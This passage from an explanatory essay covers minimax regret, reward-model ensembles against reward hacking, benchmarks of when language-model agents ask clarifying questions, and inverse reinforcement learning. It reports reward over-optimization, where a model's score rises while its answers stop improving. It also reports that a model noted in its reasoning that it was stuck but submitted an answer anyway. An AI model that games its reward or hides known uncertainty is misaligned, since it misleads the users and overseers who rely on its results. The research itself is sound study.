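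Their algorithm treats each candidate reward function as a point in space. The points for which a given policy is optimal form a region with flat sides. The algorithm crosses each side into the neighbouring region, records the policy that is optimal there, and continues until it finds no new ones. A faster version follows random straight lines through the space and settles for some of the policies. Oh and Kim compared this version with an earlier method of Regan and Boutilier's on problems with five actions, measuring how long each took to get within 5% of the minimax regret:

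| States | Dimensions of reward uncertainty | Policies optimal for some candidate (average) | Oh and Kim | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 | 3.25 s | 108.9 s |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 | 22.0 s | 356.8 s |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 | 26.1 s | 243.1 s |

With 64 states, adding a fourth dimension of uncertainty multiplied the number of policies by more than eight. So a planner that is unsure only how to weigh speed, cost and comfort has a much easier problem than one that is unsure about the reward for every action in every state.

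Recent work has found similar obstacles when the planner is unsure how the world responds to its actions. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) gives a proof based on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether every clause in a list can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. The proof constructs one Markov decision process per clause. The policy's action in a variable's state sets that variable, and the planner earns a reward of 1 if the clause is true. A policy with zero regret in every process exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together, so a fast method for minimax regret would also solve satisfiability, for which no fast method is known. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves hardness for another class of problems with uncertain transitions.

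### A rule that depends on the menu

Suppose the coach company introduces a new offer, plan E, which scores 0 for speed and 20 for cost. (It replaces the private jet of the previous section.) The best score under u2 is now 20 instead of 10, so the maximum regrets change:

| Plan | Maximum regret without E | Maximum regret with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 14 |
| D | 5 | 15 |
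| E | – | 10 |

The assistant used to rank C above B and now ranks B above C, although neither plan has changed. It can book E, which ties with B at 10 and is at least as good as B under both functions. But if E has just sold out, the assistant has to decide whether to keep counting it. If it does, it books B instead of C because of a plan that is no longer available.

The new offer is not a reason to prefer B to C, because it is no evidence of whether the client cares about cost. It does raise the stakes for a cost-minded client, who would lose 14 points by taking C, but that is a reason to book E. Maximin still ranks C above B, and so does averaging with equal probabilities on a fixed scale.

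When the assistant chooses between two options at a time, minimax regret can even make its choices circular. Suppose three candidate functions score the park hotel 2, 1 and 0, the station hotel 0, 2 and 1, and the harbour hotel 1, 0 and 2. Between park and station, the maximum regret is 1 for choosing park and 2 for choosing station, so the assistant chooses park. By the same calculation, it chooses station over harbour and harbour over park. A booking desk could use this cycle as a money pump, charging the assistant a small fee for each switch until it is back at the hotel it started with.

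The rule also depends on scale. If the designer multiplies the cost column by ten, the maximum regrets of A, B, C and D become 100, 10, 40 and 50, and the assistant books the night coach, as it did when it averaged. The designer therefore still needs a common scale, which brings the difficulties already described.

### Changing course halfway

Halpern and Leung show that an agent that minimises regret may abandon its own plan. Their example is a student with an exam in two days. She is uncertain about the exam rather than about her tastes, but the calculation is the same. The following numbers fit their conditions:

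| Plan | Utility if the exam is easy | Utility if it is hard | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play on both days | 7 | 2 | 8 |

The student plans to play on the first day and study on the second, so she plays. On the second day, she can no longer study on both days, so the most she can get if the exam is hard is now 4 instead of 10. Of the two plans that remain, studying has a maximum regret of 3 and playing has a maximum regret of 2, so she plays again. She ends up with the plan she ranked last the day before, although she has learned nothing since.

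If she keeps counting the plan she gave up, the regrets remain 6 and 8, and she studies. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent never reverses its preferences in this way if it keeps all its original options in the comparison and gets no new information. But the agent then has to care about opportunities it can no longer take, which many decision theorists consider irrational. It also has to keep a record of those opportunities, as does an agent that follows Thornley's rule for incomplete preferences.

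New information can cause reversals even in an agent that keeps such a record. In another version of the example, the student plans to play and then study, but after the first day she learns whether the exam is hard. Whether it is hard or easy, she then prefers to play again. Halpern and Leung find a condition on the agent's beliefs that prevents such reversals, but it generalises an earlier condition that they say often fails in practice. Agents that maximise expected utility don't have this problem.

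Alternatively, the student can predict what she will do. If she knows that she won't study on the second day after playing on the first, she need only compare studying on both days with playing on both days. The maximum regrets are 7 and 8 respectively, so she starts studying at once. A software planner that recomputes minimax regret each day from the remaining options could abandon its original plan, as the student might. The simplest precaution is to compute a whole policy at the start and keep to it.

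### What the bound is worth

The best argument for the rule is that it limits the loss. Regan and Boutilier point out that if a policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any candidate reward function. Averaging sets no such limit, so an assistant that is 90% sure its client cares about speed books the flight, and the client loses 10 points if they care about cost instead. If one bad booking could lose the agency a client, the limit may be worth more than a higher average. It seems worth less to an agency that makes thousands of small bookings, because good and bad results will largely offset each other.

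The limit on worst-case regret guarantees little about how well the planner does in easier cases. Beukman and colleagues show how this can hold back training. Their agent practises in mazes that an adversary chooses for high regret. Some are T-shaped, with the goal hidden in one arm, and the agent gets 1 for finding it and −1 for picking the wrong arm. The agent can't tell which arm is right, so its regret stays at 1 however much it practises. In the ordinary mazes, where the goal is worth 0.9, regret can't exceed 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-shaped mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the others. Its policy still minimises the maximum regret.

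Their remedy is to fix the agent's behaviour in the mazes with the highest regret, minimise the maximum regret over the rest, and repeat. This keeps the original limit and can only improve the worst case among the remaining mazes. In tests where some regret was unavoidable, the new method went on learning after the standard one had stalled. A similar second step would favour plan E over plan B. Both have a maximum regret of 10, but B has that regret under either function, while E has it only if the client cares about speed.

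*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that maximin, as a training objective, is susceptible to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training.

### Pessimism across reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. If they take this training too far, the language model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and its score keeps rising while the answers stop improving. One remedy is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and treat each one's score as a candidate objective.

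Coste and colleagues introduced three ways to combine the scores: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. They found that the two pessimistic rules reduced the problem. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

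The average runs over the ensemble, r is each reward model's score and β sets the degree of caution. We can picture an adversary that moves weight towards the lowest scores but incurs a penalty, proportional to β, for departing from equal weights. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights equal and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary moves all the weight to the lowest score, so the result is the minimum. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

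Suppose eight reward models give an answer 10 and two give it 0. The mean is 8 and the minimum is 0. The formula gives 5.9 when β is 5 and 0.8 when β is 0.5. For the same values of β, the variance rule gives 6.4 and −8 respectively. Since −8 is lower than any reward model's score, the approximation is too pessimistic when β is small.

Eisenstein and colleagues had found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, but their formula helps to explain this finding. The minimum discards every score but one. The variance rule uses more of the scores, but with five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

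Taking the minimum score is a maximin rule, so it is also sensitive to where each reward model's zero point is set. If one model's scores all run 5 points lower than the others', the minimum will usually come from that model unless the developer aligns the scales first. The minimum can also come from a different model for each answer, which gives the adversary more power than if it had to choose one model for the whole policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the minimum rule to a method that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

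No way of combining the scores helps if all the reward models overrate the same answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that reward models with different random starting points don't necessarily make different errors. Any worst-case rule's guarantee covers only the candidates in the set.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a much larger set. They start with a proxy reward, which only approximates the true one, and a reference policy that is already in use. The candidates are all reward functions whose correlation with the proxy, in the situations that the reference policy visits, equals a chosen number r. They give every candidate the same mean and standard deviation in those situations, which is a form of variance normalisation. The policy then maximises its reward under the worst candidate,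 which works out as:

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's, and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. If the true reward function is in the set, the policy improves on the reference policy by at least this amount, again in standard deviations. When P is 2 and D is 5, the guaranteed improvement is about 1.36 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.4, it is about −0.12, so the policy might be worse than the reference policy.

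Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic control, pandemic response, glucose monitoring and tomato watering, and on language model training. They report better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and competitive results on the true reward. An ensemble of reward models, which they tried only in the language model test, did little to improve the true reward and had a lower worst-case result than their method. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, they also scored each policy on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each level of correlation. Their method had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of levels.

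The worst-case comparison favours their method, because the method was trained on the quantity the comparison measures. They also left out runs that reached situations the reference policy never visits, where the worst candidate can be arbitrarily bad. They know of no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen value, the true reward function lies outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies.

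## Asking the user before acting

Averaging and minimax regret both lead the assistant to plan C, which isn't the best plan for either kind of client. Asking her whether she cares about speed or cost might let the assistant book a better one. But questions interrupt people, hold up the work and sometimes get wrong answers, so the assistant has to judge whether an answer is worth the trouble.

### What an answer is worth

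With equal probabilities, C's average of 6 is the best the assistant can do. If the client answers truthfully, it books A or B, whichever is worth 10 to her. The answer is therefore worth 4 points, and the assistant should ask if the interruption costs her less than that. In general, the value of information is

Σₐ P(a) × [max over x of E(u(x) | a)] − max over x of E(u(x))

Here P(a) is the probability of answer a, and E(u(x) | a) is the average utility of option x given that answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. If asking itself doesn't reduce utility, the value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. It is zero if no answer would change the agent's choice.

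An unreliable answer is worth less. Suppose the client's reply is right 80% of the time, perhaps because she answers in a hurry. If she replies "speed", the assistant's probability for u1 rises to 0.8 and plan A averages 8, which is 2 more than C, so the answer is worth 2. If her replies are right only 60% of the time, A averages 6, the same as C. The assistant still learns something about her preferences, but the answer is worth nothing because acting on it does no better than choosing C.

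The value of asking also depends on what the assistant believes. If it is 80% sure that she cares about speed, A already averages 8 points, and a truthful answer adds only 2. If asking a question subtracts 1 point, the assistant should ask only when its probability for u1 is between 0.1 and 0.9.

Once the user answers truthfully, the assistant has a single utility function to maximise, so the scale problem no longer affects the booking. It still affects the decision to ask, because the assistant has to measure the value of the answer and the burden of the interruption in the same units.

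Several questions can be worth asking together even if none is worth asking alone. Suppose the assistant can ask two questions, each with a 60% chance of a right answer, and the errors are independent. The answers agree 52% of the time. When they do, the assistant is about 69% sure of the client's function, and its best plan averages 6.9. When they disagree, it books C. The overall average is 6.48, so the two answers together are worth 0.48. The first answer alone is worth nothing, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question.

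In 2002, Boutilier treated questioning as a sequential problem in which the user's utility function is a hidden state. At each step, the planner either asks another question or makes its final decision. Braziunas and Boutilier describe this as a single process that balances the burden of interaction against the quality of the decision. Planning whole sequences of questions takes a lot of computation, so practical systems often look only one question ahead.

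### Choosing the question

The travel client has only two candidate utility functions, so one answer from her is enough to identify the right one. With more candidates, a planner needs a series of questions that gradually narrow the range. Most people find comparisons easiest to answer, such as "would you rather have this car or that one?" Each answer rules out every candidate function that ranks the two cars the other way.

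Comparisons don't show how strong a preference is, so the planner can measure it with a *standard gamble*, the kind of question that placed Bangkok on a scale between Amsterdam and Cardiff. People find it hard to name the exact chance at which they would be indifferent, so the planner can instead use a *bound query*, which fixes the chance and needs only a yes or no answer. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is at least 0.5.

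People can't meaningfully compare outcomes that differ in more than five or six attributes, so Braziunas and Boutilier mostly ask *local* questions, which involve a few attributes while the others stay fixed. The answers set the scale within each group of attributes, but the planner also has to ask a few *global* questions about complete options to set the scale between groups.

A planner with probabilities over the candidates can calculate the value of information for each possible question, subtract the utility lost by asking it, and ask the question with the highest result. Chajewska, Koller and Parr used expected value this way to choose preference questions in 2000. A planner without probabilities can ask the question that could most reduce minimax regret, and stop when the remaining regret is small enough. In the four-plan example, a truthful answer reduces minimax regret from 4 to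 0.

The regret approach handles wrong answers poorly because it treats each answer as a fact, so a single mistake can remove the user's true utility function from the set of candidates. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) raise this objection to earlier regret-based methods in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*. A Bayesian planner can instead treat each answer as evidence that might be wrong.

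### How many questions does it take?

Regan and Boutilier tested two ways of choosing bound queries about the rewards in a Markov decision process. In the simpler method, the planner asks about the reward with the widest range of possible values. In the other, it multiplies the width of each range by how often that reward is collected by its current policy, or by the rival policy against which its regret is largest, and asks about the reward with the highest product. If neither policy ever sends a delivery robot to the harbour, a planner using this second method doesn't ask what harbour deliveries are worth, however uncertain it is about them.

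On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, and used the remaining questions to prove it. By the end, the ranges for the rewards still had 68% of their original total width. The simpler method cut them to 16% but reduced regret more slowly, because it spent many of its questions on rewards that hardly affected the decision.

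Regan and Boutilier's two-server problem had 900 unknown rewards. Worst-case regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the rewards. When the planner used maximin instead, its questions covered 68% of the rewards and its policies were worse. In this problem, server software would answer the questions by running computationally intensive simulations. Two hundred questions may be acceptable there, but they are too many to ask a traveller.

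Braziunas and Boutilier's car rental problem is closer to a travel booking. It has 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. Most of their methods reduced the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even when all the questions were local. Comparisons were very effective for about the first ten questions. Only the methods that included global questions eliminated the regret.

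In both studies, simulated users answered every question correctly. The experiments therefore show how quickly correct answers narrow the choice, but not whether people can give them. Braziunas and Boutilier say that tests with people would have to account for how the wording and order of the questions affect the answers.

### Offering a choice of plans

People often can't describe their preferences until they see some options. CLEO, a program by Campigotto and colleagues, therefore shows the user two promising candidates at a time and asks which she prefers. It then revises its estimate of her utility function and offers another pair. A house buyer might discover this way that she would accept a house without a garden if there were a park nearby. CLEO allows for inconsistent answers, and Campigotto and colleagues report that it beat a leading Bayesian method on a task with only yes-or-no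 attributes.

A set of plans can also serve as a recommendation, because the user may simply take one. If she picks her favourite, the value of offering a set S is

V(S) = p₁ × max over x in S of u₁(x) + … + pₙ × max over x in S of uₙ(x)

With equal probabilities, offering A and C is worth 8 and offering A and B is worth 10. C is the best single plan, but the best pair leaves it out because the client chooses between the two plans, so the assistant doesn't have to guess which one the client would prefer.

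Suppose the assistant offers A and D instead. This pair is worth only 7.5 as a recommendation, because a cost-minded client gets D, but as a question it works as well as A and B. If she picks D, the assistant learns that she cares about cost and can book B. Offering C and D would teach the assistant nothing, since every client picks C.

Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010 that, if users pick without error, the best set of plans to recommend is also a best question to ask. To see why, take the best possible question and replace each option with the plan the agent would book if the user picked that option. In the example, D becomes B. The new set's value as a recommendation is at least as high as the old set's value as a question, and the new set is still a good question. The agent can therefore search for the best set to recommend and ask the user to choose from it.

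*Generating diverse plans to handle unknown and partially known user preferences* (Nguyen et al., 2012) studies how a planner can produce such a set. When the user's preferences are unknown, the planner looks for plans that differ in their actions, the states they pass through or the causal links between their steps. When the user is known to care about time and cost but the weight given to each is unknown, it picks a set in which the best plan for each possible weighting does well on average.

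The second method is better when available. Suppose every weight on speed from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Offering only C is worth 6, offering A and B is worth 7.5, and adding C raises this to 7.6. Also including D adds nothing, because C is better than D at every weight. A planner that looks only for different actions might still include D if D's train takes an unusual route.

### Do language-model agents ask?

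KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues built for robots in 2023, was an early attempt to make a language model ask when unsure. If someone asked for a bowl to go in the microwave and there were two bowls on the counter, the model listed several possible next steps with a confidence score for each. KnowNo used past examples to set a threshold, so that the steps above it would include a correct one with a chosen probability. If more than one step scored above the threshold, the robot asked for help. This rule depends on how many steps are plausible, but not on how bad a mistake would be.

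Language-model agents now carry out much longer tasks, such as repairing software, and their instructions often leave things out. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise 500 software issues so that important details were missing. A second model, which had the full text, played the user. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more issues than without any interaction, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full instructions. Without such a prompt, the agents didn't ask. Most of the models also struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones.

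Later models do ask unprompted if they have a tool for it, but some ask far more often than others. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed information from tasks in three benchmarks to make 285 incomplete versions, and simulated a user who could supply what was missing. On 100 versions that required online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without the user and 78% with the user available, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 gained 32 points and asked in 97% of its attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash gained 21 points and asked in 50%. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

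Agents also ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added only 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124. We would expect this if the agent saved its questions for the most important missing information.

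*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It has 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Most of these gaps become apparent only as the agent works. In one database task, for example, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" but isn't told how short a quick stop is. A simulated colleague supplies the missing fact only if the agent asks about it specifically. The table gives percentages, again with three attempts per task.

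| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
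| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

The agents look worse by solution rate than by the last two columns, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent that asks about three of four gaps fails, just like one that never asks. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report *Ask-F1*, the harmonic mean of the last two columns, which is low if either figure is low. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, would score 14.5%. The best score was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on databases.

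Models fail to ask for different reasons. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap in their knowledge, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed one. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

### Gaps that an agent can't see

How often an agent succeeds depends on what kind of information is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Over 20,160 runs, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions, 19.4% with missing context and 12.5% with a missing goal.

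When the instructions left out constraints, the agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs but never succeeded, because every finished run broke one of the omitted rules. This result partly reflects the scoring, which holds an agent to rules it was never told. But it also shows a limit of using the value of information to decide when to ask. An agent can calculate what an answer is worth only if its candidate utility functions disagree about what to do. If it never considers that a folder might be off limits, it will see no reason to ask about it.

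Agents asked the user a question in only about 9% to 11% of runs on the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result for the same agent and task under full instructions. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question would get the agent everything it needed.

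A user can therefore help most by stating the rules at the start, as Huang and colleagues recommend.

### When to ask

Answers tend to lose value as the work goes on, because the agent may already have acted on a wrong guess. According to Gulati and colleagues, an answer that would be worth V at the start is later worth at most V × (1 − c), where c is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo its work.

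To measure the effect, they supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work, whether or not the agent asked. They used 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. On tasks with online tools, the success rates over three attempts were:

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
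| Input, such as which file to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Clearly, an agent that doesn't know its goal should ask at once. Gulati and colleagues also claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their own results don't support this. In software repairs with a missing constraint, supplying the constraint 90% of the way through still gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it. Some groups were also small, with as few as five combinations of task and model.

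In another 300 sessions, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Both averages are far too late for asking about a missing goal. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking everything at the start also works poorly. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. It seems best for an agent to ask about the goal before it starts, explore before asking about details, and avoid steps it can't undo until it has the answers.

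### Teaching agents to ask

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), language models are poor at deciding when to ask questions because their training mainly teaches them to answer. Changing the prompt may not be enough to fix this, since Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

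They instead reward a model for the information it obtains. A separate, fixed model estimates the probability of the correct final answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward for the question is

log P(correct answer | request and reply) − log P(correct answer | request)

The model gets almost no reward for a vague question that leads to a vague reply. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask.

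Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward to train Qwen3 32B, an open model. The model earned 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Training improved its questions and its success rate on new tasks. Training only on databases also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than the habits of one field.

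The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked the user to clarify 85.6% of the vague instructions in a standard test set. Across all cases, it correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time.

These rewards also affect how readily the agent interrupts the user. With a gain of 0.3 for a relevant question and a loss of 0.1 for an irrelevant one, asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, even before the final reward is counted. That threshold may suit a colleague at the next desk, but not a surgeon between operations. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions can waste a user's effort without improving the result, and that irrelevant replies can offset whatever the agent learns. An agent that has learned to spot gaps still needs to know who is answering and what is at stake. It also needs a way to handle replies such as "I don't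 know", which the simulated users in these tests seldom had reason to give because they had the full instructions.

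## Inferring preferences from behaviour

A client who can't say what she wants, or has no time for questions, still gives evidence of her preferences whenever she books a trip herself. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that studies how to use such evidence. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) reverses the usual problem by starting with a policy that someone follows and looking for the reward functions that would make it optimal.

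If f stands for the visitation frequencies of the person's policy, as in the work on minimax regret, a reward function r fits the behaviour of someone who makes no mistakes when

r·f ≥ r·g for every possible policy g

Each rival policy g imposes one linear constraint on r. The reward functions that satisfy all these constraints form the kind of set that Regan and Boutilier's method takes as input, so a planner could first watch the person and then minimise its worst-case regret over that set.

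Many different reward functions often fit the same behaviour. Suppose a courier can drive or rest at every step, and always drives. We learn only that driving is worth at least as much to her as resting. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives driving 1 and resting −1. But a courier who only slightly prefers driving would get the same numbers, so the size of the gap reflects the method rather than the strength of her preference.

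### Allowing for mistakes

If the courier rests once for no particular reason, the only reward functions that still fit are those that value driving and resting equally. Researchers therefore usually assume that people take better actions more often, but not always. In a common version, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call the Boltzmann-rational model, the chance that a person takes action a in state s is proportional to

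exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. For a single choice, Q is the utility of the option. β measures how reliably she chooses the better option, and if it is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, a client who cares only about speed would pick plan A from the four plans 97.6% of the time, C 1.8% of the time, D 0.7% of the time and B almost never.

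When there are only two options, the formula becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

An advantage of one point gives x a 73% chance, and an advantage of two points gives it 88%.

Suppose the assistant starts with equal probabilities for u1 and u2 and then sees the client pick C over A. If she cares about speed, this choice lost her 4 points and had a probability of about 0.018. If she cares about cost, it gained her 6 points and had a probability of about 0.998. By Bayes' rule,

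P(u1 | C over A) = (0.5 × 0.018) / (0.5 × 0.018 + 0.5 × 0.998) ≈ 0.018

Plan B now averages about 9.8 and plan C still averages 6, so the assistant books the night coach, even though it has only ever seen her choose a train. This is sensible if she must care only about speed or only about cost. If the assistant adds a third candidate that weighs speed and cost equally, and gives all three the same prior probability, the posterior probabilities are about 0.01 for speed, 0.57 for cost and 0.42 for the mixture. Plan B still has the highest average, but it falls to 7.8.

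The inference also depends on what the assistant thinks the client could have chosen. If A had sold out and she was really choosing between C and D, her choice had a probability of 0.73 under both functions, so it is no evidence about which is hers. An assistant that didn't know A had sold out would be 98% sure of one function without good reason. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

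The errors that make this model necessary also help the planner infer how strongly a client prefers one option to another. Under the model, a client who picks x over y 88% of the time values x about two points more, whereas the choices of a client who never errs reveal only the order. Even the order may be incomplete, because if that client always takes plan B, the planner can't tell whether they rank C second or last. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, used a related model of noisy behaviour to resolve some of the ambiguity that remains even when a planner has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

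### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some ambiguity remains however long the planner watches. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, so that function always fits the behaviour of a person who never errs. Under the noisy-choice model, it fits only if she chooses at random. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the noisy-choice model, larger rewards make her choices more reliable, just as a higher β does, so a planner that doesn't know β can't tell strong preferences from careful choices.

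A less obvious change is to add a *shaping term* to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s':

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The function Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 at the railway station and 0 everywhere else. Travelling from home to the station then earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Going on to the city loses 10 points, but one step later, so the loss is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. Along any route, all the added terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such terms preserve the optimal policy, and that any change other than shaping or rescaling may alter it unless we assume more about the environment.

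Rewards that depend on chance events add another kind of ambiguity. If a train is late half the time, a reward function that gives 10 points when it is on time and takes away 10 when it is late averages zero, the same as one that gives nothing either way. A person who maximises her expected total reward will therefore behave the same way under both.

These ambiguities are harmless if the planner discounts the future as the person does and faces the same probabilities. The reward function it infers may contain strange numbers, but that function still ranks policies in the right order.

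### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A planner seldom knows the person's discount factor exactly, and a small error can matter. Suppose Φ at the station is 1,000 instead of 10. If γ is 0.9, travelling to the station earns 900 points, and leaving a step later loses 1,000, which is discounted to 900, so the detour is still worth nothing. But if the client's real discount factor is 0.89, the loss is discounted to 890. The inferred reward function then gives the pointless detour a total of 10 points, as much as her favourite plan.

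Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that if a planner infers a person's reward function using a discount factor that differs at all from the person's, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they regard as very large. The same holds if the planner is slightly wrong about how actions affect the world. Even a small error in a probability can change the average reward. If a punctual train earns 1,000 and a late one −1,000, the average is zero when the train is punctual 50% of the time, but 20 when it is punctual 51% of the time.

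These are worst cases. A planner that favours small, simple rewards is unlikely to put 1,000 points on a railway station. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of the bad results, but the designer would have to be sure that the person's true one was still among them.

Small errors in the record of a client's behaviour can also mislead the planner. A client who prefers C to D by 0.01 points picks C 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. The planner would need well over 100,000 choices to tell them apart with much confidence. A wrong inference does a client little harm if her choices are nearly random because she barely cares, but it may do her a lot of harm if they are nearly random because she is exhausted.

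Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had shown, however, that a wrong β does no harm when the planner knows the whole policy, since it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. β still matters when the planner has little evidence. If the assistant had used a β of 0.05 instead of 1 when the client picked C over A, its probability for u1 would have fallen only to 0.44, and it would have booked C instead of the coach.

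Psychologists have found larger departures from the standard models. People tend to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and many dislike risk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. This suggests that improving the model is worthwhile in practice, even though the theory offers no guarantee for a nearly correct one.

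### Separating preferences from irrationality

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but systematic ones don't. Suppose a client always clicks the first result on a booking site, and the site lists flights first. An assistant that uses the noisy-choice model will soon be certain that she cares about speed. We might hope it could learn about her habit from the same records, by finding the combination of preferences and habits that best explains her choices.

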